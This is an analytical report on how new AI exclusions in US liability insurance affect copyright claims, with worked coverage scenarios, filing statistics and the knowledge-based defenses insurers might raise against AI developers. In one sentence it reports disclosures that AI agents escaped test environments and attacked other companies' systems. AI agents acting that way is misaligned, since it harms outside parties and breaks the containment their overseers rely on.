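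Berkley's exclusion applies to more than generative AI. Its definition, which Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* reproduces, includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and outputs include predictions, recommendations and decisions. The wording closely follows the OECD's definition of AI. Governments want a broad definition when they decide which systems to monitor, but in an exclusion that breadth could remove cover for claims that involve a credit-scoring model or a program that forecasts demand.

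The word "development" in the exclusion is important for developers because training a model is development on any reading. The exclusion would therefore apply to a suit over training data even if nobody had used the model yet. *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, notes that the exclusion also applies to an insured's "statements, disclosures, or representation" about AI. It would probably apply, then, to an investor suit that accuses a developer's leaders of hiding its copyright risk.

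Similar wording has appeared in employment practices and crime insurance. In Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, a specialist, Bretschneider, summed up Berkley's approach as excluding "any dependence upon any utilization of AI". Levine and colleagues report that Philadelphia Indemnity and Hamilton Select had also introduced AI exclusions by March 2025.

Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* warns that some insurers are narrowing cover through revised forms and definitions. A policyholder therefore cannot always find the change by looking for a clause with AI in its title. For example, a tech E&O insurer could redefine the services it covers so that they no longer include a model's output. A claim over that output would then be uninsured even though the policy had no AI exclusion.

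| Policy | Copyright cover before 2026 | What an AI exclusion can remove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CGL | Only for the policyholder's own advertisements | Claims over advertisements made with generative AI |
| Tech E&O | Varies. Some forms cover copyright in software products, and some do not exclude copyright claims | With Berkley's wording, any claim that arises from using or developing AI |
| Media liability | Yes, for published content. Some forms exclude software and wrongful access to websites | Claims over published content made with AI |
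| Cyber | Usually little or none | Whatever copyright cover the policy had |
| D&O | Rarely for infringement itself, but often for investor suits that follow a copyright loss | With Berkley's wording, those investor suits |

### A retailer whose advertisement copies a photograph

A furniture retailer asks an image generator for a picture of a sofa in a sunlit room and uses the result in an online advertisement. The picture closely matches an existing photograph, and the photographer sues.

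Under the standard CGL form with no AI endorsement, the retailer has a strong claim to coverage. The picture promotes the retailer's own goods, so it is an advertisement, and the photographer alleges that it infringes copyright. The intellectual property exclusion has an exception for copyright infringement in an advertisement, and the exclusion for media and internet businesses does not apply to a furniture retailer. The insurer must defend the suit and pay any reasonable settlement, less any deductible.

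If the policy includes CG 40 47 or CG 40 48, the retailer will probably have to pay for both the defense and the settlement. An image generator made the infringing picture, so even a court that reads exclusions narrowly would have trouble finding coverage. CG 35 08 alone changes nothing for this claim, because it does not affect Coverage B.

The insurer might still pay some of the retailer's legal costs. A photographer who finds a copied picture online may not know how the retailer made it, and a complaint for copyright infringement doesn't have to mention AI. In many states, an insurer decides whether it must defend mainly by comparing the complaint with the policy. If the complaint doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to hire lawyers at the start and dispute cover only after it learns about the image generator. Fenwick describes a related problem, "classification risk", in which a company's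 cover can depend on how the other side words its complaint.

The retailer should also check its other policies. Fenwick lists tech E&O, media liability and CGL as the lines that might cover a claim over infringing AI-made marketing material. A furniture shop has little reason to buy tech E&O, but it may have media cover, sometimes as part of a cyber policy. A media policy that does not mention AI should cover the claim. If the retailer's media policy has the clause that Dubose and Van Houten quote, it has probably lost that cover as well.

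Suppose that an outside agency made the picture with AI and told the retailer it was a stock photograph. The retailer has still infringed the copyright, because innocence is not a defense. ISO's endorsement probably removes the cover, since the injury arose out of generative AI, even though the retailer never used it. An exclusion for AI use "by the insured" probably doesn't remove the cover, unless the agency counts as an insured under the policy. A retailer that bans AI could therefore still lose its cover because of a supplier.

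### A developer that publishers sue over training

A start-up copies two million news articles from the web and trains a chatbot on them. The chatbot also fetches new articles and summarizes them for subscribers. Several publishers sue over both the training and the summaries.

Under the CGL policy, the start-up has no cover for either claim, because the copies are not in its advertisements and the intellectual property exclusion removes cover for other copyright claims. An AI endorsement therefore makes almost no difference. It might matter only if a claim alleged that the start-up's own marketing reproduced part of an article, for instance in a screenshot of the chatbot. Even then, the insurer could argue that the start-up is an internet business and has no copyright cover under Coverage B.

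The start-up has a better chance of coverage under tech E&O. If the policy resembles Beazley's 2014 form, the start-up can argue that the publishers are alleging copyright infringement with respect to a software product. If the policy covers negligent errors in general and has no intellectual property exclusion, the start-up can rely on rulings like the one against Hiscox. Either argument could be enough to make the insurer pay for a defense, though the start-up might not win coverage for damages and the insurer can object that the copying was deliberate. Berkley's exclusion would defeat both arguments because the suit arises out of the development of AI, so the start-up would lose more from that clause than from all of ISO's endorsements together.

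Media liability insurance fits the claims over summaries better than the claims over training. The start-up publishes the summaries, so they are arguably its own media content, provided that the policy lists the chatbot among the outlets it covers. An insurer using Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s form would rely on the exclusions for software and for wrongful access to websites. The start-up could answer that a summary of a news story is text rather than software, and that a public web page is open to anyone. If it won that argument, the insurer might also have to defend the claims over training, because in many states an insurer that must defend one claim in a suit must defend the whole suit.

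The exact wording of an AI exclusion would matter if a media or technology insurer adopted one. ISO's wording applies only if the injury arises out of a system that is "trained on data". But the start-up copied the articles before it had trained anything, so it could argue that the copying led to the model and did not arise out of it. The insurer would reply that the start-up copied the articles only to build the model, and that this connection is enough. Under the clause that Dubose and Van Houten quote, the start-up could argue that training a model is not a "use" of generative AI. These arguments do not help with the summaries, which the finished model writes, and they fail against Berkley's wording because it includes development.

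If the publishers won and the start-up's investors then sued its directors, the directors would turn to the D&O policy. Without an AI exclusion, the insurer might still rely on an intellectual property exclusion to deny coverage. The outcome could depend on the exclusion's wording. An investor's claim is for misleading statements, so it might fall outside an exclusion of claims "for" infringement but within an exclusion of claims "arising out of" it. Berkley's AI exclusion would leave the directors with a much weaker argument for coverage.

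### The dispute over breadth

Lawyers who represent policyholders argue that the exclusions remove less than they seem to. Jones Day cites the settled rules that an insurer must write an exclusion in clear language and that courts read exclusions narrowly, giving words their ordinary meaning. Crawford agrees but adds that courts read "arising out of" broadly. This conflicts with the rule of narrow reading when the phrase appears in an exclusion, and states resolve the conflict differently. New York courts, for example, often ask whether the loss would have happened but for the excluded thing, a test that insurers can meet fairly easily.

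The rule about ambiguity also helps only if the wording is ambiguous. It will not help the furniture retailer much, because a picture from an image generator arises out of generative AI on any reading. It could help the designer who took a chatbot's suggestion and copied a photograph by hand. Crawford gives an example for wording like Berkley's, in which an email program suggests a reply with a serious typo and an employee sends it without checking. A court might well decide that careless proofreading caused that loss. The exclusions were "untested" in April 2026, according to Dubose and Van Houten, so insurers and policyholders have mostly had to argue from older cases about other exclusions.

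Insurers defend the exclusions by pointing out that they never priced the risk. Lyons explains that AI can turn one error into thousands of similar claims at once, and that insurers have little loss history to estimate the cost from. His example is a badly calibrated vision system that passes an entire run of defective goods before anybody notices. Insurers faced a similar problem about twenty years ago, when they realized that ordinary policies were covering hacking losses. They responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

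This argument is stronger for some copyright claims than for others. Insurers have been pricing suits over copied photographs in advertisements for decades, and a photographer loses no more when a model makes the copy. But the number of claims may be new. If a popular image generator tends to reproduce a particular photograph, hundreds of its users could infringe the same copyright in the same year, and one insurer might cover many of them. That is a good reason for the insurer to charge more or limit its total exposure, but a weaker reason to refuse cover to a single shop with one copied picture.

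The price an insurer had in mind also has little effect on what an existing policy covers. Courts apply the words of the policy, so an insurer that sold one without an AI exclusion usually cannot add the exclusion later by showing that it had not thought about AI. Levine and colleagues describe the policyholders' view that AI is "just another cause of loss", so a policy that covers a kind of injury covers it whether or not AI caused it.

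Crawford goes further and argues that the new exclusions are a strong sign that older policies cover AI losses, because insurers would not otherwise need them. PropertyCasualty360's analysis of ISO's endorsements contains support for both sides. It describes generative AI as an exposure "not contemplated" in the standard policy, and the exclusions as a way "to clarify this intent". But it also concludes that adding one will generally result in "a reduction of coverage", because the policy did not specifically exclude AI before, which implies that the policy already provided some cover. Crawford's inference is sound for the retailer's advertisement, but it doesn't help the developer under a CGL policy, because the clause that removed training claims was already there in 2001.

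Policyholders could also argue that an AI exclusion makes a policy's cover illusory, a possibility Policyholder Pulse raises for some of them. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exclusion that leaves the buyer with practically nothing for its premium. A retailer would have a weak argument about its CGL policy, which would still cover injury claims from customers who trip in its shop. A start-up whose only product is a chatbot would have a much better case if its E&O policy contained Berkley's exclusion, since almost any customer's claim would arise out of AI.

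## Are insurers really retreating, and did the filings cause it?

By mid-November 2026, more than 60 American insurance groups had filed AI exclusions with state regulators, but nobody had published the number of policies that contain one. Most of the known filings came before the publishers' brief became public on 17 September. No insurer is known to have changed its terms because of the brief.

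### The sequence

In most states, an insurer must file a new policy form with the state insurance regulator before using it. ISO published its generative AI exclusions in July 2025, and insurers began filing them a month later, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

The subject reached the general press that November, when the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. According to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, AIG told regulators that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately but wanted the option in case claims became larger and more frequent. Wilkins's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* also included AIG's statement, though its headline suggests a much more dramatic situation.

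| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2025 | ISO publishes its generative AI exclusions |
| August 2025 | Insurers begin filing them with the states |
| November 2025 | The Financial Times reports the requests by AIG, Great American and Berkley |
| January 2026 | ISO's exclusions take effect |
| February 2026 | Monthly filings peak at 413 |
| April 2026 | Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway have also filed |
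| 31 July 2026 | 2,369 exclusion records are in force |
| 17 September 2026 | The redacted passages of the publishers' brief become public |
| 13 November 2026 | An opinion article puts the number of insurance groups that have filed at more than 60 |

By the summer of 2026, the total number of AI exclusion filings by insurers was still growing, but the busiest month had been February. Press reports from that summer can give the impression that filings were surging then. In July, Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quoted Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, on an "AI exclusion boom". She had seen insurers submit more and more filings.

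### Asking, receiving, attaching and denying

An exclusion costs a policyholder money only after the insurer has requested permission to use it, received that permission, added the exclusion to the policy and refused a claim because of it. There is less evidence of each step than of the one before it.

Many insurers have filed to exclude generative AI from their coverage. Insuraviews, a company that turns state filings into searchable data, analyzed more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers accounted for over 60 percent of the generative AI exclusions, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone for almost 28 percent. More insurers have filed since then. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, puts the total at more than 60 groups but adds that not all of them had put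 the exclusions into use.

About 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions in the Insuraviews data were for umbrella and excess policies, which generally pay only after a loss has used up the limit of an ordinary policy. Such an exclusion would make no difference to the advertising agency that copied three photographs, because its claim cost $290,000, well within its $1 million limit.

By 21 April, regulators had approved over 41 percent of the AI exclusions and rejected fewer than 1 percent. Most of the rest were presumably still pending. In some states, "file and use" laws let an insurer treat a form as approved if the regulator doesn't reject it in time. When regulators did reject an exclusion, they objected that it was too broad, failed to define generative AI, removed the duty to defend or conflicted with a state AI law.

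It is much harder to find out how many policies now contain an exclusion. In April, John Farley of the insurance broker Gallagher told Business Insurance that "a few carriers" were starting to adopt ISO's forms. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write those forms and talks to insurers about them, but told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expected the answer to emerge only as policies came up for renewal.

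Filing a form is weak evidence that an insurer uses it, because insurers often file forms they may never need. Big “I” calls such a form a "back-pocket tool", which an insurer might attach only to the policies of high-risk customers. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that helps insurers assess AI risk, made the same point in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026): "Just because it's filed doesn't mean that it's been implemented". She also thinks many companies have already lost cover without noticing. This is plausible, since insurers attach endorsements at renewal and few customers read them closely, but it is one specialist's impression.

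Competition also gives insurers a reason to avoid excluding AI. McMullin pointed out that a broad exclusion makes a policy less attractive when nearly every business uses AI, and that some insurers may prefer to keep the risk and charge more for it. Big “I” described the market in 2026 as softening, which means insurers were competing harder for customers, and a business with several offers can turn down the one that excludes AI.

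There is no public example of an insurer refusing a copyright claim under one of the new exclusions. In July, McMullin knew of no leading court case on how to interpret them, and in December Lyons was still writing about "coming" coverage fights. But insurers refuse claims in private letters, which usually become public only if the policyholder sues. ISO's exclusions are also less than a year old, and under an occurrence policy they do not affect advertisements that ran before the insurer added them.

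Insurers have identified few AI claims of any kind so far. In November 2026, the insurer Allianz reported that confirmed AI losses remained relatively low and that AI did not make the top 20 in its claims data (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Allianz believes the true number is higher, because insurers record many AI losses as cyber, D&O or product liability claims.

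### The count of 2,369 records

The most widely repeated count comes from Trades Coverage, a firm licensed to sell insurance. It searched state filings up to 31 July 2026 and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 2,369 (58 percent) were already in force. It had found none in mid-2025.

Each record belongs to one state, so an insurer that files the same exclusion in 40 states produces at least 40 records, and more if it files for several kinds of policy. The 4,078 records average about 68 for each of the 60 groups that Phillips mentions. The two figures come from different dates and possibly different methods, but they suggest that a few dozen insurance groups could account for all the records.

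The count therefore cannot show what share of the market uses the exclusion. A record from a small insurer in Idaho counts as much as one from Travelers in California, and "in force" means only that the insurer may use the exclusion in that state, whether or not it does. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cited the 2,369 records the day before the unsealing. Its headline may be true, since one large insurer could add the exclusion to thousands of policies in a month. But the records do not establish it, and some cover umbrella, package and E&O policies rather than CGL.

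Trades Coverage focused on building contractors, and 3,955 of the records are for policies that contractors and other small businesses commonly buy. Only 123 are for other kinds of policy, including D&O. The count is also a poor guide to surplus lines insurers, which specialize in unusual or high-risk business and generally do not have to file their forms. They can add an AI exclusion without it appearing in the state records. This gap matters more for AI developers than for contractors, because developers have the kind of unusual risks that surplus lines insurers cover.

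### RAND's finding that most insurers are silent

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, of the think tank RAND, published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* on 16 September 2026, one day before the unsealing. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, they examined enacted state laws and insurers' filings in SERFF, the electronic system that state regulators use. They also used databases of 713 public incidents involving generative AI and 249 lawsuits over it.

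Romanosky and Robinson divided insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those whose policies do not mention AI. The last group is the largest. An insurer can belong to more than one group, for example by excluding AI from its general liability policies and covering it in its cyber policies.

RAND used filings to identify the insurers that exclude AI, but inferred by elimination which insurers were silent. This method would count an insurer as silent even if it had narrowed its cover by revising a definition, which Fenwick describes as "quiet" erosion of coverage. It would also count an insurer as excluding AI if it had filed an exclusion but never used it, even though its customers' policies still do not mention AI.

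Romanosky and Robinson also had no data on how many insurers had adopted ISO's exclusions. ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80 percent of American property and casualty policies, but the exclusions are optional additions to those forms. That figure is therefore only a rough measure of how many policies could include the exclusions, not how many do.

Insurance Business covered the study on 18 September, the same day it ran its headline about insurers backing away. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a split market with no clear standard. Both articles can be right if a minority of insurers is withdrawing and most have said nothing. But "insurers are backing away" describes the market poorly, because the most common position is silence. A policy that does not mention AI still covers a retailer whose AI-made advertisement copies a photograph.

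The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) also estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI was in silent cover, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reported in July. AIUC sells AI insurance and benefits if insurers and their customers worry about unpriced risk, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, most of the AI risk insurers held in mid-2026 was still in policies that did not mention AI.

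Some insurers were also confirming or adding cover for AI. On the day of the unsealing, Beazley confirmed that its cyber and tech E&O policies expressly cover AI. Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reported this alongside new AI cover from another insurer, CFC.

### Why insurers say they want exclusions

Insurers' main worry is that one faulty model could cause many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's malfunctioning AI agent, but not a failure at an AI supplier that caused a thousand losses at once.

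Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year, costing $10 million, and will rarely see more than 20. Suppose instead that all 1,000 businesses rely on the same AI model, which has a 1 percent chance per year of a fault that causes a claim against all of them. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. It would need far more capital to survive the bad year, and a premium based on the average cost would not pay for that capital.

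Estimates of how large such an event could be are guesswork. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reported a scenario from AIUC, co-written by Kalinich, in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. For comparison, the September 11 attacks caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, after which insurers restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to share the cost. Tom's Hardware reported that Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded any event that could affect many customers at once, which is consistent with this worry about very large losses.

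Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on. Better records may take years, because most insurers are not set up to track AI claims and employees often use AI tools without telling anyone. But the lack of past claims can also be an argument against exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, cited "very limited claim activity to date" when he warned in October that broad exclusions would create confusion, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Brokers represent the businesses that buy insurance, so Marsh has an interest in keeping cover broad.

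The third common reason is opacity. Dennis Bertram of the insurer Mosaic called large language models "too much of a black box". Mosaic covers some software that contains AI but declines to cover the risks of models like ChatGPT. Opacity seems a weaker reason for copyright than for other losses. A person can see that a generated picture matches a photograph without understanding how the image generator works, although an insurer would still have trouble predicting how often that will happen.

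Lam argued that exclusions can keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who can't exclude a risk that the premium doesn't pay for may refuse to insure the customer at all. For a business that hardly uses AI, a policy with an AI exclusion is better than no policy.

### How much of this concerns copyright?

Insurers and journalists have mostly used other kinds of loss to explain the exclusions. Tom's Hardware gave three examples in its account of the Financial Times report:

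- A solar company sued Google for $110 million in damages, alleging that its AI search summaries had defamed the company.
- Air Canada had to honor a discount that its chatbot had invented.
- The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million when staff believed a digitally cloned executive on a video call.

By October 2026, the concern in Saini's report was rogue agents, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems.

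The Insuraviews presenters said that insurers filing exclusions for Coverage B were responding to deepfakes, other synthetic media and intellectual property infringement. As an example, they said that Barkley & Associates, which publishes exam guides for nurse practitioners, sued the study platform Quizlet for copyright and trademark infringement. An insurer that chooses CG 40 48, which changes only Coverage B, is presumably worried about claims of this kind, though defamation and privacy claims also fall under Coverage B.

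A Gallagher study found that copyright claims made up 11.2 percent of AI-related lawsuits, slightly less than patent claims at 11.9 percent. In the database that RAND used, 150 of the 249 generative AI lawsuits, or 60 percent, concerned intellectual property or improper training. That share is much larger partly because the database covers only generative AI, and partly because the category includes more than copyright.

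Even the higher figure does not explain the general liability exclusions, because those lawsuits are mainly against developers. Sellers wrote on 1 October 2026, in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, that brokers' deployer clients "barely register in the data yet". Standard CGL policies had already excluded most claims over training data since 2001.

For most businesses, the loss of copyright cover looks like a side effect of exclusions that insurers wanted for other reasons. An insurer that adopts ISO's broadest form because it fears injuries from faulty AI advice also stops covering claims over copied photographs. Copyright may well matter more to insurers of media companies and developers, but the state filings contain little information about those insurers.

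### Did the filings cause the retreat?

The unsealed documents cannot have caused decisions that insurers had already made. ISO published its exclusions 14 months before the unsealing, and monthly filings peaked seven months before it. The idea of a retreat was not new either. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies published *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) on 4 September, the day the publishers filed the redacted version of their brief.

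The documents could still have sped up a retreat already under way, but later reports give other explanations. On 21 October Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, reported brokers' warnings about ISO's forms, which had been available since January. Doyle and other Marsh executives described how AI risks accumulate and how hard it is to separate AI from other causes of a loss. Lyons cited simultaneous claims and the lack of loss history. No insurer is on record as having added an exclusion, raised a price or declined a customer because of what Hecht, Turley or Nadella said.

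Most insurers had little reason to react to the unsealed documents. Hecht's opinion of AI training doesn't affect whether a furniture shop's next advertisement will copy a photograph, and the insurers that filed the general liability exclusions mostly cover businesses like that shop. The documents matter more to an insurer that covers an AI developer, because they may affect whether a court finds willful infringement. The terms that OpenAI and Microsoft negotiate with their insurers are private, so those insurers could have reacted without the public knowing.

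Copyright litigation in general has probably had some influence. The publishers first sued in 2023, many other copyright owners have sued since, and McMullin listed intellectual property first among the subjects of AI lawsuits. Insurance Journal described the growth in AI lawsuits as another reason for exclusions. That growth was visible long before September 2026.

A court ruling would give insurers a better reason to react than the brief does. RAND thinks AI losses could accumulate through "legal shock", among other ways. This is a decision that makes a common practice unlawful for many companies at once. If Judge Stein ruled that training on news articles is infringement, every developer that had done it could face similar claims. Deployers would be less exposed because most don't train models, but a ruling against AI-written summaries could affect businesses that publish them.

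It is also early to look for a reaction. An insurer that decided in September to add a new exclusion would have to draft it, file it in each state and wait for customers' policies to expire. Many commercial policies renew on 1 January, so any change the documents prompted might first appear in policies for 2027.

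## Could insurers use the unsealed statements to refuse a claim?

The publishers want to prove that OpenAI and Microsoft knew they were infringing, because that would raise the damages. Insurers could use the same proof to deny the two companies coverage. They refused to pay for deliberate wrongs long before AI exclusions existed, and Shumaker warns that they can use older policy wording to reject AI claims too.

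The unsealed remarks about theft and replacing journalism are fairly weak evidence for refusing a claim. The evidence about pirated books in the authors' parallel case is much stronger.

### Exclusions for deliberate wrongdoing

Most professional and media policies exclude deliberate or dishonest acts. The decided case closest to a developer's position concerns Frontier, an internet provider that film and record companies accused of letting its customers pirate their works. Frontier's policy covered infringement of intellectual property other than patents and trade secrets. It excluded "intentional or knowing wrongful" acts, "willful violations of the law" and profits to which Frontier was not entitled. Some of the insurers argued that these exclusions ruled out coverage for all the piracy claims, because a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it knew about or profited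 from the infringement.

The Delaware judge Sheldon Rennie (2025) rejected that argument in *Frontier Communications Holdings, Inc. v. Indian Harbor Insurance Company*. At least one court had held that recklessness is enough for this kind of liability, and a company can be reckless without knowingly doing wrong. Rennie also pointed out that the insurers had expressly excluded patents and trade secrets and could have done the same for copyright.

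Insurers have a better argument when liability depends on intent. In TransCore v. Caliber One (2009), a Pennsylvania appeals court found that a company accused of inducing patent infringement had no cover, because it could be liable only if it had acted knowingly and its policy excluded knowing acts. In 2026 the Supreme Court held in Cox v. Sony that an internet provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. Chambers' *California*, an overview of insurance law from the insurers' side, concludes that Cox strengthens the case for refusing cover.

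The main accusation against developers, by contrast, is direct infringement, which doesn't require knowledge. The publishers say that OpenAI and Microsoft themselves copied the articles. A court could hold a developer liable without deciding what anybody knew, and the developer's insurer would then have to prove knowledge separately. It would look for evidence in internal documents like Hecht's.

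Insurers probably could not refuse a claim just by proving that the copying was deliberate, since developers openly copy on purpose and argue that the law allows it. The law firm Hunton describes a coverage dispute over a train collision. The insurer Lloyd's argued that the train operator, Connex, knew its employees used mobile phones against company rules and knew the danger to passengers. A Los Angeles court, applying New York law, still made the insurers pay because they had not shown that Connex knew the injuries would follow directly from its own intentional acts. By similar reasoning, a developer that knew training might be unlawful did not necessarily infringe knowingly. Hecht's "perhaps" would help Microsoft make that argument.

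Many policies also apply the exclusion only after a final judgment that the policyholder acted deliberately. The strictest wording requires that judgment to come in the original lawsuit, so the insurer cannot prove the point later in a dispute over cover. RSUI v. Murdock (2021) concerned two leaders of the fruit company Dole. A judge had found after a trial that they breached their duties in a buyout, partly through fraud, but the case settled before final judgment. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the exclusion did not apply. A memo that has not been tested at trial is weaker evidence than a judge's findings, so it would not trigger the exclusion either.

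### California Insurance Code § 533

California law limits what an insurer may pay, regardless of the policy's terms. Section 533 frees an insurer from liability for "a loss caused by the wilful act of the insured", but not for losses caused by negligence. This could matter to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. Microsoft is based in Washington state, and any of the three could have policies governed by another state's law.

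"Wilful" has a narrower meaning in section 533 than in copyright law. According to Blank Rome's *California Corner*, the section applies to conduct intended to cause harm and generally not to reckless or grossly negligent conduct. A jury can find copyright infringement willful because the infringer was reckless, so a finding of willfulness would not automatically exclude the loss from coverage under a California policy.

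A dispute between Office Depot and the insurer AIG depended on the same distinction. Office Depot had been sued for making false claims for public money. In 2017 a trial court ruled that section 533 freed AIG from paying any of the $77.5 million in liability or $15 million in defense expenses, the law firm Carlton Fields reported. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later reversed the decision because a company can break the false claims law through recklessness.

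Another ruling is more worrying for developers. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that an insurer can rely on section 533 even if no court has made a final finding of willful conduct, as the law firm Wiley reported. The policyholder, also a law firm, had settled a malicious prosecution suit before trial. A clause that requires a final judgment may therefore protect a California company less than it expects.

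The Ninth Circuit went further in March 2025. Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Insurer Had No Duty To Defend Suit* (2025) describes the case, in which a competitor accused United Talent Agency of stealing its clients and employees. The agency settled, and the court held that its insurer, Markel, did not have to pay for the settlement or the defense. The legal blog The D&O Diary called the opinion troublesome because the competitor had alleged willful conduct but never proved it.

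Section 533 doesn't normally stop an insurer from paying for a defense. But United Talent's policy provided for the insurer to "advance" legal costs, not to defend the company, and the trial court treated the advance as part of the indemnity that section 533 forbids, according to The D&O Diary (2024). Large companies that prefer to choose their own lawyers often buy this kind of policy, so a big California developer could be in a worse position than a small business whose insurer has an ordinary duty to defend it.

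The publishers' claims still differ from the one against United Talent, because a company can infringe copyright without meaning to harm anyone, whereas it is hard to poach a rival's clients and staff unintentionally. An insurer could more easily argue that downloading books from a pirate site was willful.

### What the company knew when it bought the policy

A claims-made policy can cover conduct from before it began, so insurers use prior-knowledge clauses to exclude claims that the policyholder knew about, or should have foreseen, before a set date. In Coregis v. Baratta & Fenerty (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an insurer's refusal to cover a law firm for malpractice because the firm knew the relevant facts before the policy began and a reasonable lawyer would have expected a claim.

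Application forms usually ask whether the buyer knows of anything that might lead to a claim. If the buyer gives a false answer that mattered to the insurer's decision, the insurer can often rescind the policy, canceling it from the start. Rescission is more drastic than an exclusion because it also takes away the defense and the cover for every other claim. This argument does not always succeed. Anderson Kill, a law firm that represents policyholders, describes a trial in which the jury rejected insurers' arguments that a state government had acted willfully and hidden an important fact.

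In 2015 the insurer Beazley argued that it didn't have to cover the internet provider Cox in a piracy suit by the music company BMG, partly because of what Cox had known. According to TorrentFreak, Beazley cited a letter of January 2012 warning Cox that it risked copyright claims if it didn't forward infringement notices to its customers. Beazley said that Cox had made ignoring the notices a deliberate business policy, and that BMG had sued a few days before the insurance began on 1 December 2014. *Cox Not Owed Coverage In User Piracy Suit, Insurer Says* (Lowrey, 2015) reported that the insurers also relied on an exclusion for intentional unlawful acts. The insurers dropped the case a few months later, so no court ruled on these arguments.

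To refuse a claim on these grounds, an insurer of OpenAI or Microsoft would need a document older than the policy. A remark that Hecht made after Microsoft bought its insurance cannot show that Microsoft gave a false answer when it applied. Every insurer in the market has known since 2023, when the authors and the Times sued, that training can lead to copyright claims, so a developer could hardly have hidden the risk at later renewals. These defenses are most useful against policies that a developer bought before the first lawsuits.

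### Repaying wrongful gains

Courts often hold that giving back something you had no right to keep is not a loss, so insurance doesn't cover it. In Level 3 v. Federal Insurance (2001), shareholders accused the telecommunications company Level 3 of obtaining their shares by fraud. The company settled, and an appeals court held that its insurer did not have to cover the settlement.

An insurer can use this rule without proving what anyone knew. If a court ordered a developer to hand over its profits from infringement, the insurer would have a good argument for refusing to reimburse the developer. It might also argue that damages based on an unpaid license fee only make the developer pay what it should have paid at the start. Statutory damages fit the rule less well, because a court can award them without measuring any gain. Frontier's insurers made a similar argument based on their exclusion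 for wrongful profit, and Rennie rejected it too.

### Whose knowledge counts

Many policies count only the knowledge of certain senior people, such as the chief executive, chief financial officer and general counsel. Frontier's policy used the term "executive officer" to decide when the company had learned of a claim. Under such a clause, a memo by a research director would probably not count against Microsoft unless the insurer could show that an executive had read it and agreed.

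Turley runs ChatGPT and might count as senior under a broad definition. But he was writing about whether AI products replace journalism, and a company can know it is taking a competitor's customers without believing it is breaking the law. Nadella would count as senior under any definition, but his statement that anyone who wants paywalled material should license it was testimony in the lawsuit, so it is weak evidence of what he believed at the time of the training.

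Executives' private papers could be more useful to an insurer. In March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). If those pages discuss where the training data came from, they would be evidence of what a top officer knew.

One person's knowledge may affect insurance cover at one company but not at another. Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the brief for the authors, states that Benjamin Mann was one of the OpenAI employees who downloaded books from the pirate site Library Genesis, or LibGen. Mann later cofounded Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that two music publishers have since sued Anthropic over songs they say it took from pirate sites, naming Mann and the chief executive, Dario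 Amodei, as individual defendants. Even if all these allegations are true, Mann's knowledge might not affect OpenAI's cover under an executive-officer clause, but it could affect Anthropic's.

### The order to disclose lawyers' messages

A ruling about the LibGen books shows how judges use internal messages to assess willfulness. An OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books in 2018, and the company put them into two datasets used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022. OpenAI's lawyers first told the authors that the company had deleted them because they were no longer in use, but later withdrew that explanation and argued that the reasons were confidential legal advice.

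On 24 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to disclose its messages with lawyers about the deletion. She had read a sample in private and found the messages "likely probative of willfulness", meaning they would probably help to prove it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). Wang also reasoned that OpenAI's denial of willful infringement amounted to a claim that it had acted in good faith, which gave the authors a right to see its lawyers' advice.

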